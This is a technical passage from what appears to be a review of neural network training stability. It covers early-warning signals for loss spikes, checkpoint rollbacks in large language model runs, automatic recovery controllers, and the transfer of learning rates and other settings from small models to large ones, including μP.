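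The theory shows that chaos need not prevent good generalization, provided that enough other directions contract strongly. It does not show that chaos itself helps. By this measure, chaos can only add complexity, because the dimension is zero when every direction contracts. The bound concerns average loss on data like the training data, so it does not restrict how a network handles longer sums, or sentences that its training examples left ambiguous.

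### Stable loss and predictable behavior

A map of stable loss is most useful for predicting behavior near the edge of failure. *The FID Lottery* (2026) compares image generators of four sizes at ten learning rates, with ten seeds for each combination. Training became unstable only at the highest rate, where some runs succeeded and others diverged under the same settings. The timing of grokking also varies more near its boundary. When Kataria repeated ten settings with five seeds each, the standard deviation of the delay was typically 8 percent of its average, but 18 percent for a setting near the boundary.

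But moving away from the edge does not guarantee predictable behavior. Zhao and colleagues' language models had a smooth distribution of training loss even when their test performance split into two groups. Ahn and colleagues' network trains predictably below the critical learning rate, but it consistently fails to learn the useful feature. The stability limit identifies settings where training may fail, but a separate test is needed to determine what the successful runs have learned.

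Such a test needs several runs, and their average can be misleading. If half the runs score 0 percent and half score 100 percent, the average of 50 percent describes none of them. A few successes are weak evidence of reliability. If 30 percent of runs fail to learn a skill, five independent runs will all succeed about 17 percent of the time, and ten runs will all succeed about 3 percent of the time.

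## Warning signs during a training run

Few laboratories can afford several full training runs of a large model, so most have to rely on warning signs that appear during the run. Bifurcation theory suggests what some of these signs should look like, but a sign that is clear in a small experiment may be of little use in a run that lasts for months.

### Slower recovery and alternating deviations

Suppose random shocks keep pushing a system away from a fixed point, and each update multiplies the deviation by m. As m approaches 1, each shock takes longer to fade, so the shocks accumulate and the variance grows. Successive deviations also become more alike, so their correlation approaches +1. Ecologists and climate scientists look for this pattern, called critical slowing down, as a sign of an approaching abrupt change.

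At a flip bifurcation, m approaches −1 instead. Recovery slows and the variance grows as before, but successive deviations have opposite signs, so their correlation approaches −1.

Let R be the sharpness divided by the stability limit, so that the bifurcation happens at R = 1. For gradient descent with steady noise, the correlation between successive deviations along the sharpest direction is 1 − 2R, with or without momentum. The variance is ησ²/(2λ(1 − R)), the formula *Physics-Inspired Optimizers beyond the Edge of Stability* gives for averaged momentum. The table applies these formulas to rising sharpness at a fixed learning rate.

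| R | Correlation between successive deviations | Variance relative to R = 0.5 | Updates to halve a deviation, no momentum | Updates to halve a deviation, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 13 |
| 0.75 | −0.5 | 1.3 | 1 | 13 |
| 0.9 | −0.8 | 2.8 | 3 | 13 |
| 0.99 | −0.98 | 25 | 34 | 13 |

Momentum keeps the weights recovering from small disturbances at a constant rate almost up to the stability limit. Timing that recovery would therefore give practically no warning, but the variance and the correlation would both give one.

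The alternation appears in the gradient or the weights along the sharpest direction, but it appears in the training loss only if the two sides of the valley differ. On a parabola, deviations of x and −x have the same loss, so the correlation between successive losses is the square of the correlation in the table and rises toward +1.

A more serious problem is that many networks reach the limit through progressive sharpening and then train there for thousands of updates, so the signs would appear in both their good and bad runs. Similarly, Yang's ratio β/β_c passed its critical value even in networks that never generalized.

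### Delayed loss of stability

As in the parabola example, an oscillation becomes visible only some time after the sharpness has slowly passed the limit. *Physics-Inspired Optimizers beyond the Edge of Stability* calculates the delay with the entry-exit relation, a result by the mathematician Neishtadt:

∫ Λ(R) dR = 0, integrated from R_in to R_out

Λ(R) is the logarithm of the factor by which a deviation changes at each update. R_in is the value of R at the start of the sweep, and R_out is its value when the deviation returns to its original size. The relation means that growth above the limit has to make up for all the shrinking below it.

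With β = 0.9, Λ stays at about −0.053 almost all the way to the limit, then climbs to 0.57 at R = 1.1. A sweep that starts at R = 0.5 therefore exits at R = 1.080, and one that starts at 0.1 exits at 1.118. The speed of a slow sweep hardly affects these values, but it determines how many updates the delay lasts. Going from R = 1 to 1.080 takes 80 updates if R rises by 0.001 per update, and 800 if it rises by 0.0001. The loss curve looks normal throughout the delay. Without momentum, the delay is longer. For a sweep that starts at R = 0.9, the relation gives an exit at about 1.11, compared with 1.029 at β = 0.9.

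Noise shortens the delay, and once it sets the size of the deviation at the crossing, the starting point no longer matters. The exit then comes approximately when

∫ Λ(R) dR = ρ ln(x_c/s), integrated from 1 to R_out

where ρ is the rise in R per update, s is the size of the deviation at the crossing and x_c is the size at which it becomes noticeable.

The paper tests this on a network with two hidden layers, trained with full-batch momentum on 2,000 images of clothing. After 1,500 ordinary updates, the learning rate was reset at every update so that R rose at a nearly constant rate. A second copy of the network, shifted slightly along the sharpest direction, took the same steps, and the distance between the copies was the deviation. In 81 sweeps, the deviation shrank by up to eight orders of magnitude, then grew back to its original size at exactly the update that a linear model predicted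 from the measured sharpness.

At ρ = 0.003, sweeps that started at R = 0.1 and 0.9 exited at R = 1.115 and 1.020, close to the 1.118 and 1.029 given by the entry-exit relation. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁷ to each entry of the gradient moved the exit to between 1.05 and 1.06 for every start up to 0.5. With a standard deviation of 10⁻⁵, the exit came as soon as R passed 1. Minibatch noise is usually far larger, so the long delays probably matter mostly for full-batch training.

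The theory was less accurate when the sharpness rose by itself. In a 32-layer residual network, the overshoot was larger in runs that crossed the limit faster, as expected. But in 11 of 15 runs it was larger than the simplified model allowed, and the paper does not identify what determines its size.

### Warnings from training logs

Measuring sharpness takes a lot of computation, whereas most training software already records the loss and the size of the weights. Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026), in *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation…*, tested whether such logs give advance warning of loss spikes. They trained small transformers on addition modulo 97 for 8,000 updates, using AdamW without weight decay in four configurations. They defined a spike as starting when the loss over the next ten updates was typically at least ten times the median of the previous 200,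 and well outside its usual fluctuations.

For each of 21 warning rules, they used 16 runs to choose a threshold that allowed at most two false alarms per 10,000 updates. They then applied the rules unchanged to 16 new runs, which contained 23 spikes. Some of the results:

| Statistic | Log | Detections out of 23 | False alarms per 10,000 scored updates | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of successive residuals | weight norm | 23 | 2.34 | 0.951 |
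| Minimum loss | loss | 23 | 2.34 | 0.946 |
| Roughness | loss | 23 | 2.44 | 0.960 |
| Dimension estimate | loss | 22 | 2.44 | 0.949 |
| Minimum gradient norm | gradient norm | 22 | 2.34 | 0.917 |
| Minimum attention entropy | attention | 15 | 1.59 | 0.911 |
| Maximum attention score | attention | 4 | 1.70 | 0.645 |

A detection is a spike with at least one warning in the 500 updates before it. A false alarm is a warning outside all of these 500-update intervals and outside the recovery period after each spike. The AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen moment in one of these intervals gets a more alarming score than a randomly chosen moment elsewhere, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. None of the columns measures lead time, so a warning 500 updates before a spike counts the same as one just before it. Karlov and Kravatskiy used lead time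 only to break ties when they selected the rules.

The study was designed to test the dimension estimate, which treats every 20 consecutive losses as a point in space and estimates how many dimensions the resulting cloud of points fills. It did no better than roughness, which is just the standard deviation of the changes in log loss divided by that of log loss itself. With only 23 spikes, the top five rules in the table are practically tied.

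The dimension and roughness rules both gave a warning when their values were low. For a series that fluctuates around a constant level, roughness is √(2(1 − ρ)), where ρ is now the correlation between successive values. Low roughness therefore means a correlation near +1, which is expected of the loss before a flip bifurcation. But a smoothly falling loss also has low roughness, and Bai and colleagues found this pattern before spikes caused by Adam's lagging second moment. The rules may have been fitted to the smooth fall before that one kind of spike. The weak result for attention scores also suggests that growing scores did not cause these spikes. The ranking could be different in a network where growing scores do cause spikes.

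### Temporary growth below the limit

With momentum, a deviation can grow for a while even if every multiplier is smaller than 1. The state then consists of the weights and their velocity, and the eigenvectors of its Jacobian are not perpendicular to each other, which makes the system non-normal. A small deviation can consist of two large components along these eigenvectors that nearly cancel. When the components change at different rates, they stop canceling and the deviation grows before it dies out. Over t updates, it grows by at most a factor of κρᵗ, where ρ is now the size of the largest multiplier and κ measures how close the eigenvectors are to pointing in the same direction.

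*Non-normal spectral signatures of instability in neural network training dynamics* (Ghosh, 2026) proposes κ as a warning signal. Its main test used a network with 241 parameters, trained for 600 updates on artificial data with heavy-ball momentum of 0.9 and η = 0.18. Nine loss spikes occurred between updates 15 and 95. κ was mostly between 50 and 500 during that period and mostly between 10 and 30 after update 100. The largest multiplier stayed between 1.00 and 1.04 throughout, so it did not distinguish the two periods.

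κ was less convincing as an early warning. It gave no lead before the spikes at updates 33 and 48, and a lead of 10 to 45 updates before later ones. The sharpness gave longer leads, of 23 to 85 updates, but all of them are measured from a single crossing near update 10, when the sharpness crossed 2/η, or 11.1. The stability limit for heavy-ball momentum at these settings is about 21.1, so the crossing did not mark the actual loss of stability.

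The signal also did not carry over to other runs. With Adam there was no clear pattern, and the largest multiplier rose to about 33 while the loss converged normally, because the calculation treats Adam's rescaling as fixed. When Ghosh repeated the momentum experiment with five seeds and a gentler start, κ was between 30 and 100 even though there were no sharp spikes, so a threshold of 50 taken from the first run would have produced false alarms.

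The difficulty arises partly because κ depends on the units of velocity. In Ghosh's one-weight example, with a curvature of 5, one update can enlarge a deviation about fivefold. If velocity is instead measured as the step it would produce, the same update can enlarge a deviation only 1.4-fold, and κ falls from about 6 to 1.6.

### Spikes and rollbacks in K2-Horizon

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models, gives an unusually complete record of loss spikes in large runs, covering six language models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters. A spike begins when the loss is more than five times its typical fluctuation above its recent median, and ends when the loss has stayed less than twice that fluctuation above the median for three updates. When a spike did not pass, the team resumed training from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the run. The software saved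 a checkpoint about every 250 updates, so the report counts any return of more than 250 updates as a rollback.

| Model | Updates | Spikes on the final path | Spikes on discarded branches | Rollbacks | Deepest rollback (updates) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3 | 6,005 |
| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 1 | 453 |
| 7B | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43 | 22,124 |
| 32B | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 13 | 2,747 |
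| 36B | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 5 | 2,072 |
| 375B, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 29 | 4,217 |
| 375B, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 11 | 3,761 |

The 7B model needed far more rollbacks than the 32B model trained on the same batches, so size alone does not explain the differences between models. Thirty-five of the 375B model's 40 rollbacks followed a spike. The model's final training curve leaves out 69 percent of its phase 1 spikes because they happened on branches that the team later discarded.

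In the team's previous model, K2-V2, the vast majority of spikes fell in the first 40 percent of training. In the five larger K2-Horizon models, that share was between 43 and 67 percent. The team suspects the difference arose because these models held the learning rate at its peak throughout pretraining, whereas K2-V2 lowered it gradually. The 0.9B model also lowered its learning rate, and 91 percent of its spikes came early. This fits the explanation, but the model differed in size and batch size too.

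The most persistent failure came near update 199,540 of phase 1. The loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18, and the team resumed from update 199,500. Of the six later attempts that reached update 199,538, five spiked there or within the next four updates. The run finally got past this point after the team went back to update 196,000. More spikes followed, and the team restarted from update 200,500 more than forty times before a rollback to update 200,000 got the run past them.

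The success of the detour suggests that the state of the weights and optimizer mattered as well as the data at that point. By update 199,500, the run was apparently already headed for a spike, and a good warning signal would have had to detect this while the loss was still normal.

*K2-Horizon* reports that the gradient norm, which many teams watch, gave a clear signal only in the last ten updates before a spike. An increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of the norm over those updates nearly doubled the odds of a spike in both phases. Increases 11 to 100 updates before a spike made no measurable difference. The paper also notes that the late rise may be part of the spike itself. Bai and colleagues' measure for Adam, the curvature along the gradient, has a similar problem because their rule needs a value from the next update.

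### Base rates

The usefulness of an alarm depends on how common the event is. If events occur at a rate b, the detector catches a fraction d of them, and false alarms occur at a rate f, then the share of alarms that are correct is

db/(db + f)

Karlov and Kravatskiy report false-alarm rates that are all multiples of about 0.106 per 10,000 updates, which implies that they scored about 94,000 updates. The roughness rule's rate of 2.44 therefore corresponds to about 23 false alarms, which equals the number of spikes. Even in the experiment where the rule caught every spike, only about half of its alarms were correct.

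The next table assumes that the rule would still detect every event and raise false alarms at the same rate in large runs. For the K2-Horizon models, only failures that led to a rollback count as events.

| Run | Events | False alarms | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformers | 23 | 23 | 50% |
| 375B, both phases | 35 | 110 | 24% |
| 7B | 43 | 268 | 14% |
| 32B | 13 | 268 | 5% |
| 3.7B | 1 | 268 | 0.4% |

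The detector is equally good in every row. Its AUROC would also stay at 0.96, because AUROC does not depend on how rare the events are. In practice the rule would probably do worse, because its threshold comes from a different task and a run with one rollback provides almost no data for retuning it.

Few of the 375B model's spikes called for any action. Half of the phase-1 spikes on its final path lasted four updates or fewer, and the 3.7B model had 225 spikes but only one rollback. Counting every spike as an event, including those that needed no action, would make the figures look much better, because the 375B model had more spikes per update than the small transformers.

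Whether false alarms matter depends on how one responds to them. Saving an extra checkpoint at each alarm would add little overhead. Going back 250 updates at each of the 110 false alarms would repeat 27,500 updates, or 6 percent of the 375B run. Lowering the learning rate every time could slow training even more.

### Automatic recovery

Predicting damage is less important when a system can undo it quickly. K2-Horizon's monitor checked the recent losses every 30 minutes and restarted the run from a checkpoint if ten consecutive losses were all above 0.97 and at least one was above 1.2. These thresholds were suited to the 375B model's normal loss of about 0.9 and would need to be reset for another model. The monitor could also return to the same bad checkpoint repeatedly, as it did at update 200,500. The team allowed this so that repeated failures would alert an engineer, who could then choose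 how far to go back.

*Automatic Stability and Recovery for Neural Network Training* (Or, 2026) describes a controller that checks each update before accepting it. The controller measures the loss on 16 fixed held-out examples and compares it with a running average from earlier accepted updates. If the loss exceeds the average by more than a tolerance ε, the controller restores the last accepted weights and optimizer state. Restoring the weights alone would leave the effects of the bad update in Adam's running averages.

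Or tested the controller on an image classifier and a small transformer, in runs of 250 updates with 20 seeds. Starting at update 120, Or multiplied the gradients by 300 for ten updates. With the controller, the loss stayed much lower than in uncontrolled runs and returned to normal sooner. The study did not test natural spikes, however, and an artificial shock this large is easy to recognize and ends by itself.

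K2-Horizon's repeated spikes would be harder for such a controller to handle, since going back one update would leave the run in the same dangerous stretch. The controller could also miss a slow failure, because each accepted loss moves the average up and a gradually rising loss may never exceed it by ε. Or's guarantee allows the worst accepted loss to rise by as much as ε per update. A strict tolerance, however, could block the temporary rises in loss through which catapults and self-stabilization move a network to a flatter region.

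### Benchmark drops without a spike

Monitoring only the loss will miss changes in behavior that don't affect it. After pretraining, the K2 Team trained its models further on more carefully selected data. At update 20,000 of this stage, the 3.7B model's score fell by about 28 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and by about 15 points on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. *K2-Horizon* reports no corresponding loss spike. By the next checkpoint tested, both scores had risen above their levels before the drop. The 375B model had similar but milder drops on a reasoning test and a programming test.

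The report does not give a cause. The model may have briefly stopped answering in the expected format, which was the main difference between the two groups of language models that Zhao and colleagues trained. A team that stopped at that checkpoint would have had a much weaker model despite a normal loss curve. Only the benchmark tests revealed the problem, and a drop that began and ended between two tests would have gone unnoticed.

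## Predicting stable settings for large models from small ones

Practitioners choose the settings for a large run before any warning appears. They usually test settings on small models and extrapolate the results to the target size. This works only if small models fail in the same ways as large ones and practitioners know how each setting should change with size.

### Reproducing large-model failures in small models

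Several teams had reported instabilities in large transformers that did not appear in small ones with the same settings. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that two of these do appear in small transformers at higher learning rates. They are the growth of attention scores and the growth of output logits that causes late divergence. Query-key normalization helped at small sizes too. Without it, the learning rate at which models diverged fell as the models grew, but a 1.2-billion-parameter model that used it trained to a low loss at a learning rate of 0.3.

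Wortsman and colleagues defined learning-rate sensitivity to compare models. They trained each model at seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3, capped the final losses at the initial loss, and averaged how far these losses were above the lowest one. Suppose a model starts at a loss of 10.4, reaches 3.0 at five of the rates and fails at the other two. Its sensitivity is 2 × (10.4 − 3.0)/7, or about 2.1. Readers still need the full curve of loss against learning rate to see at which rates the model failed.

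Sensitivity increased with model size even with query-key normalization, and it increased faster with added depth than with added width. It decreased with longer warmup and when the weight-decay step was made independent of the learning rate, as in the original form of decoupled weight decay.

In the same study, the researchers predicted that a larger model would diverge before they trained it. For models without query-key normalization, they recorded the largest attention score at update 2,000 and fitted a curve of score against model size at each learning rate. Every model with a score above 10,000 had diverged. At a learning rate of 0.01, the curve predicted a score above that value for a model with 4.8 billion parameters. They then trained the model, and it diverged, with its largest score close to the prediction. When they forced large scores on a model with 10 million parameters, its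 loss got worse at scores of about 1,000. By 10,000, its loss was worse than that of a model with no attention layers.

Gradients also shrank as models and learning rates grew, and at the largest size they were close to the default value of Adam's constant ε, 10⁻⁸. Adam divides by √ν + ε, so if √ν is also 10⁻⁸, ε halves the update. Lowering ε to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss of a 4.8-billion-parameter model, while raising it to 10⁻⁶ made the model diverge. Bai and colleagues stopped a spike in a small network by raising ε to 0.1, so a value that stabilizes one network can be too large for another with much smaller gradients.

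### Maximal update parametrization

The maximal update parametrization (μP) gives a rule for transferring settings from narrow networks to wider ones. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) compared it with standard scaling on fully connected networks with widths from 256 to 8,192. The best learning rate shifted about tenfold over this range with standard scaling but stayed about the same under μP.

Standard scaling fails because updates add up differently from random weights. In a network of width n, a hidden unit sums n products, each of a weight and an input. At the start the weights are random, so the products partly cancel and the sum grows only as √n. Giving the initial weights a standard deviation proportional to 1/√n keeps the sum's typical size constant as width grows. But an update is aligned with the inputs that produced it, so its contributions reinforce each other and their sum grows as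 n. Adam moves each weight by about η. With inputs of size 1 and η = 0.001, one update can change a unit by about 1 at width 1,000 and by about 2 at width 2,000. Halving η at the larger width brings the change back to about 1.

The table shows what μP prescribes when the width of every hidden layer doubles, for example from 1,024 to 2,048:

| Weights | Standard deviation of initial weights | SGD learning rate | Adam learning rate |
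|---|---|---|---|
| Input layer | unchanged | doubled | unchanged |
| Hidden layers | divided by √2 | unchanged | halved |
| Output layer | halved | halved | halved |

Biases follow the learning rates in the first row. Transformers also need attention scores of q·k/d instead of the usual q·k/√d.

A linear network with one hidden layer shows why the output layer needs a lower learning rate. Its output is the sum of uᵢvᵢ over n hidden units, where the input weights uᵢ have variance 1. With standard scaling and a learning rate of 1, the first SGD update adds θuᵢ to each output weight vᵢ, where θ depends on the error. This changes the output by θ times the sum of uᵢ², or about θn. With θ = 0.1, the change is about 102 at width 1,024 and 205 at width 2,048. Under μP, the output layer's learning rate is 1/n, so the change is about 0.1 at both widths.

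*A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (Yang, Simon and Bernstein, 2023) derives μP from the single condition that, in each layer, the largest singular values of the weight matrix and its update should both scale as √(outputs/inputs). For a square hidden matrix, these values should stay constant as the width grows. Muon's updates satisfy this without any correction to the learning rate because their singular values are all about 1.

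*Tensor Programs V* tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings to train one with 6.7 billion, which outperformed the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size. Tuning took 7 percent as much compute as the final run. But the theory behind μP covers only changes in width. For depth, batch size and training time, the paper had only experiments on transformers, and it listed weight decay among the settings that do not transfer.

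### The best learning rate and the highest stable one

The highest stable learning rate may not transfer across model sizes even if the best one does. In Wortsman and colleagues' tests, μP kept the best rate steady across sizes, but it did not reduce learning-rate sensitivity or remove the need for query-key normalization at high rates. A team can therefore use μP to find a good rate without learning how much higher the rate could go before training becomes unstable.

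*Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) reports that adding weight decay at the best learning rate changed the loss by at most 0.4 percent in all three architectures tested. At three times that rate, however, weight decay in one architecture raised the loss by 0.50 at width 256 and lowered it by 0.31 at width 1,024.

In *Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer*, Noci, Meterez and colleagues (2024) looked for a link between learning rate transfer and sharpness. Under μP, they trained a network of width N at learning rate Nη₀, where η₀ is the rate tuned on the small model, so they multiplied the sharpness by N to compensate. In a two-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the rescaled sharpness followed nearly the same path at every width and leveled off near 2/η₀, while the loss curves for different widths gradually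 separated. Under another scaling, in which very wide networks hardly change their internal features, sharpness fell as width increased and the best learning rate did not transfer.

Noci and colleagues explain the μP result for a two-layer linear network. They rewrite its updates in terms of a few summary variables, and width then drops out of the equations. Only the starting values still depend on width, and their differences shrink as 1/√N. If training ends at a minimum that is just at the edge of stability, its rescaled sharpness lies between

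2/η₀ and 2/η₀ + η₀‖w*‖²/D

where w* is the vector of weights the network has to learn and D is the number of inputs. Neither bound contains the width.

Similar sharpness at the plateau is weak evidence that sharpness explains transfer, because two widths trained at the same learning rate would both settle near the stability limit even if their best rates differed. Comparing networks of different depths provides a better test. With a depth version of μP, sharpness settled below the limit but still followed similar paths at different depths, and the best rate transferred. With two or more layers in each residual block, as in Vision Transformers, sharpness followed different paths at different depths and the best rate shifted. Transfer therefore does not require sharpness to reach the stability limit, but the experiments do not prove that similar sharpness causes transfer.

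### Tests across depth, batch size and weight decay

Newer schemes try to transfer settings across several dimensions at once. Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, extend μP to all the dimensions in the title. They note that settings must be rescaled to transfer between batch sizes. Their rescaling rule approximates training as continuous motion with random noise and chooses settings that keep this motion roughly the same. The approximation requires small effective steps, which a run oscillating at its stability limit may not have.

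Width transfer has also held in mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only part of the network. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) compared models with 5.6 and 20.7 billion parameters, the larger one twice as wide. Their best learning rates matched at every training length up to 100 billion tokens, though both fell slightly with longer training.

Researchers disagree about the role of weight decay in learning-rate transfer. According to *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026), Kosson and colleagues consider it central. In the paper's own experiments, weight decay mainly made the loss at larger sizes easier to predict, but with a fixed number of updates it also raised the loss in the limit of large models. Weight decay could not fix an unstable scaling scheme, and the learning rate transferred without it under the most stable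 scheme. Transfer also became less reliable when the amount of data grew with the model.

*Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* likewise found that the best learning rate barely depended on weight decay. But its runs lasted only 2,000 updates, too few for weight decay to take full effect at the larger width, so weight decay might still affect the best rate in long runs.

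### Loss curves that coincide

In long runs with AdamW, the learning rate and weight decay act largely through their product. The effect of an earlier update fades over about 1/(ηλ_W) updates, the timescale familiar from grokking. As a fraction of a run with T updates, this memory is

τ = 1/(ηλ_W T)

If ηλ_W is 0.0001 and the run has 100,000 updates, τ is 0.1, and the final weights mostly reflect the last tenth of training. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), two runs with the same ηλ_W had nearly identical training losses, but the run with the larger learning rate had query and key weights about twice as large in one layer. Runs with matching losses can therefore differ in quantities that affect stability.

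In *Scaling with Collapse*, Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) divided each model's training loss by its final value and plotted the result against the fraction of training completed. Under μP, the curves of different model sizes nearly coincided when the models had the same learning-rate schedule, the same number of training tokens per parameter and the same τ. The curves of Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta, do not coincide, because τ and the number of tokens per parameter vary across the family.

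A small model's loss curve can serve as a reference for a large run. In a run with 1.8 billion parameters, the raw loss turned upward only after 90 percent of training. But it had begun to deviate from the curve of a 500-million-parameter model at about 60 percent, just when the job restarted on a different allocation of computers. Bergsma and colleagues traced the problem to a numerical fault in the code that computed the loss. After they fixed it and restarted from a point before the deviation, the run followed the smaller model's curve.

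The method has two weaknesses as a way to detect numerical faults during training. The final loss is unknown during a run, so Bergsma and colleagues estimated it by aligning the loss from 25 to 50 percent of training with the reference. A fault in that stretch could distort the estimate and partly mask the resulting deviation. Some deviations also were not caused by numerical faults. With 234 tokens per parameter, the training loss of larger models fell below the reference late in training, while their loss on held-out data stayed as expected.

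Coinciding curves also reduce the compute needed for tuning. Bergsma and colleagues fitted partial runs to predicted curves, which let them choose a nearly optimal weight decay after 30 percent of training for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and after 10 percent for a 3.3-billion-parameter model. Choosing the run with the lowest loss so far worked for the larger model but not for the smaller one.

### Retuning for longer training

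A rule for width does not determine how the learning rate should change with training length. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Xing and colleagues) distinguishes transfer, as in μP, from fitting a formula to smaller runs. Formulas for training length are mostly fitted. *Scaling Optimal LR Across Token Horizons* (Bjorck, Benhaim and colleagues, 2025) studied the question in large experiments. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) gives their result as a best rate proportional to the number of tokens to the power −0.32, so with ten times as many tokens the best rate is 48 percent of the original.

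Theory has been less accurate here. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) cites two derivations that give an exponent of −1/2, which would cut the learning rate to 32 percent of its original value. The paper found this reduction too large and used −1/3 instead, based on its own fits and those of Bjorck and colleagues.

The fitted formulas can fail too. In *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 22 to 707 million parameters on up to 100 billion tokens. A power law fitted to smaller runs underestimated the best learning rate at larger scales. They attribute this to the size of the weights. In networks with normalization layers, the effect of a step depends mainly on its size relative to the weights, and at low learning rates the weights take longer to settle at a steady size.

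Fitting the relative step size instead of the ordinary learning rate gave better forecasts. The small-scale runs used 13 percent as much compute as a full-scale sweep. With the relative step size forecast, reaching the best loss would take 1.2 percent more compute, compared with 17 percent more with the learning-rate forecast. The learning-rate forecast was too low, which wastes compute but is less likely to make a run diverge than a rate that is too high.

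Part of the apparent effect of training length on the best learning rate may come from warmup. In *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026), the best run tested for a 100-million-parameter model spent 39 percent of its 128,000 updates on warmup. High learning rates were competitive when warmup was this long, so tests limited to short warmups could wrongly suggest that long runs need lower rates.

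Everett and Qiu (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis*, retuned several settings together for models with 51 to 253 million parameters, trained on up to 256 times the standard 20 tokens per parameter. The best weight-decay coefficient grew as the square root of training length. Each update still decays the weights less in a longer run, because they divide the coefficient by the number of updates. For a run 16 times as long, the coefficient is four times as large, and each update shrinks the weights a quarter as much.

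The best momentum settings also changed. Everett and Qiu describe them by the memory 1/(1 − β), measured in updates. The table gives the best values for the smallest model at the standard length and at 128 times that length:

| Optimizer and coefficient | Standard length | 128 times the length |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW, β₂ | 20 updates (β₂ = 0.95) | 1,280 updates (β₂ ≈ 0.9992) |
| Muon, β | 20 updates (β = 0.95) | 640 updates (β ≈ 0.9984) |
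| SOAP, β₂ | 40 updates (β₂ = 0.975) | 1,280 updates (β₂ ≈ 0.9992) |

SOAP, like Muon, rescales whole weight matrices. Longer memory required a lower learning rate with all three optimizers. For AdamW, the trend conflicts with the usual remedy for spikes, which is to lower β₂. Bai and colleagues saw fewer spikes as they lowered it from 0.999. Everett and Qiu expect very long memories to become unstable, particularly early in training. Many neighboring values performed about equally well, so a practitioner worried about spikes could choose a shorter memory than the best one with little loss in performance.

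The preferred schedule also reversed, from linear decay of the learning rate at the standard length to cosine decay at 8 and 32 times that length. Some schedules need less retuning. *Anytime Pretraining* (2026) tested a constant learning rate with weight averaging, using settings chosen at 4 times the compute-optimal length. Its loss stayed within 0.0051 of the loss with cosine decay at up to 32 times the compute-optimal length.

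### Derived rules, fitted rules and forecasts of failure

μP and bifurcation analysis answer different questions. μP controls how much an update changes the network's internal values, which depends on the gradient and the inputs. The stability limit depends on curvature, which μP does not set directly. The table compares the main rules:

| Rule | Basis | Did it forecast a failure? |
|---|---|---|
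| Attention scores above 10,000 | fitted curve and observed cutoff | yes, for one model |
| Gradients close to Adam's ε | trend across sizes and Adam's formula | it exposed a problem already present in the largest model |
| μP | calculation of update sizes | no |
| Similar sharpness across widths | stability theory for a two-layer linear network, experiments elsewhere | no |
| Learning rate by training length | fitted, with a derived exponent that was too large | no |
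| Coinciding loss curves | experiments, with a partial explanation from a noisy parabola | no, but it showed a fault earlier than the raw loss |

The one clear forecast was based on small models that had already diverged, not on the stability limit. One confirmed case is little evidence of how often such forecasts succeed.

*A Solvable Model of Adaptive Learning Rate Rescaling* (2026) notes that curvature sets the range of stable learning rates, so learning-rate transfer depends on how curvature changes with model size. If the rescaled sharpness of a small model follows the same path as that of a wider one, measuring it would show when the wider model will reach its stability limit. Noci and colleagues found such agreement in image networks and GPT-2, but they did not test larger models because measuring sharpness takes so much computation. Even an accurate forecast would only show when a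 model will reach the edge of stability, where many runs train successfully.

Small models also cannot reveal a failure that needs more updates than they receive, such as a time-bomb spike.
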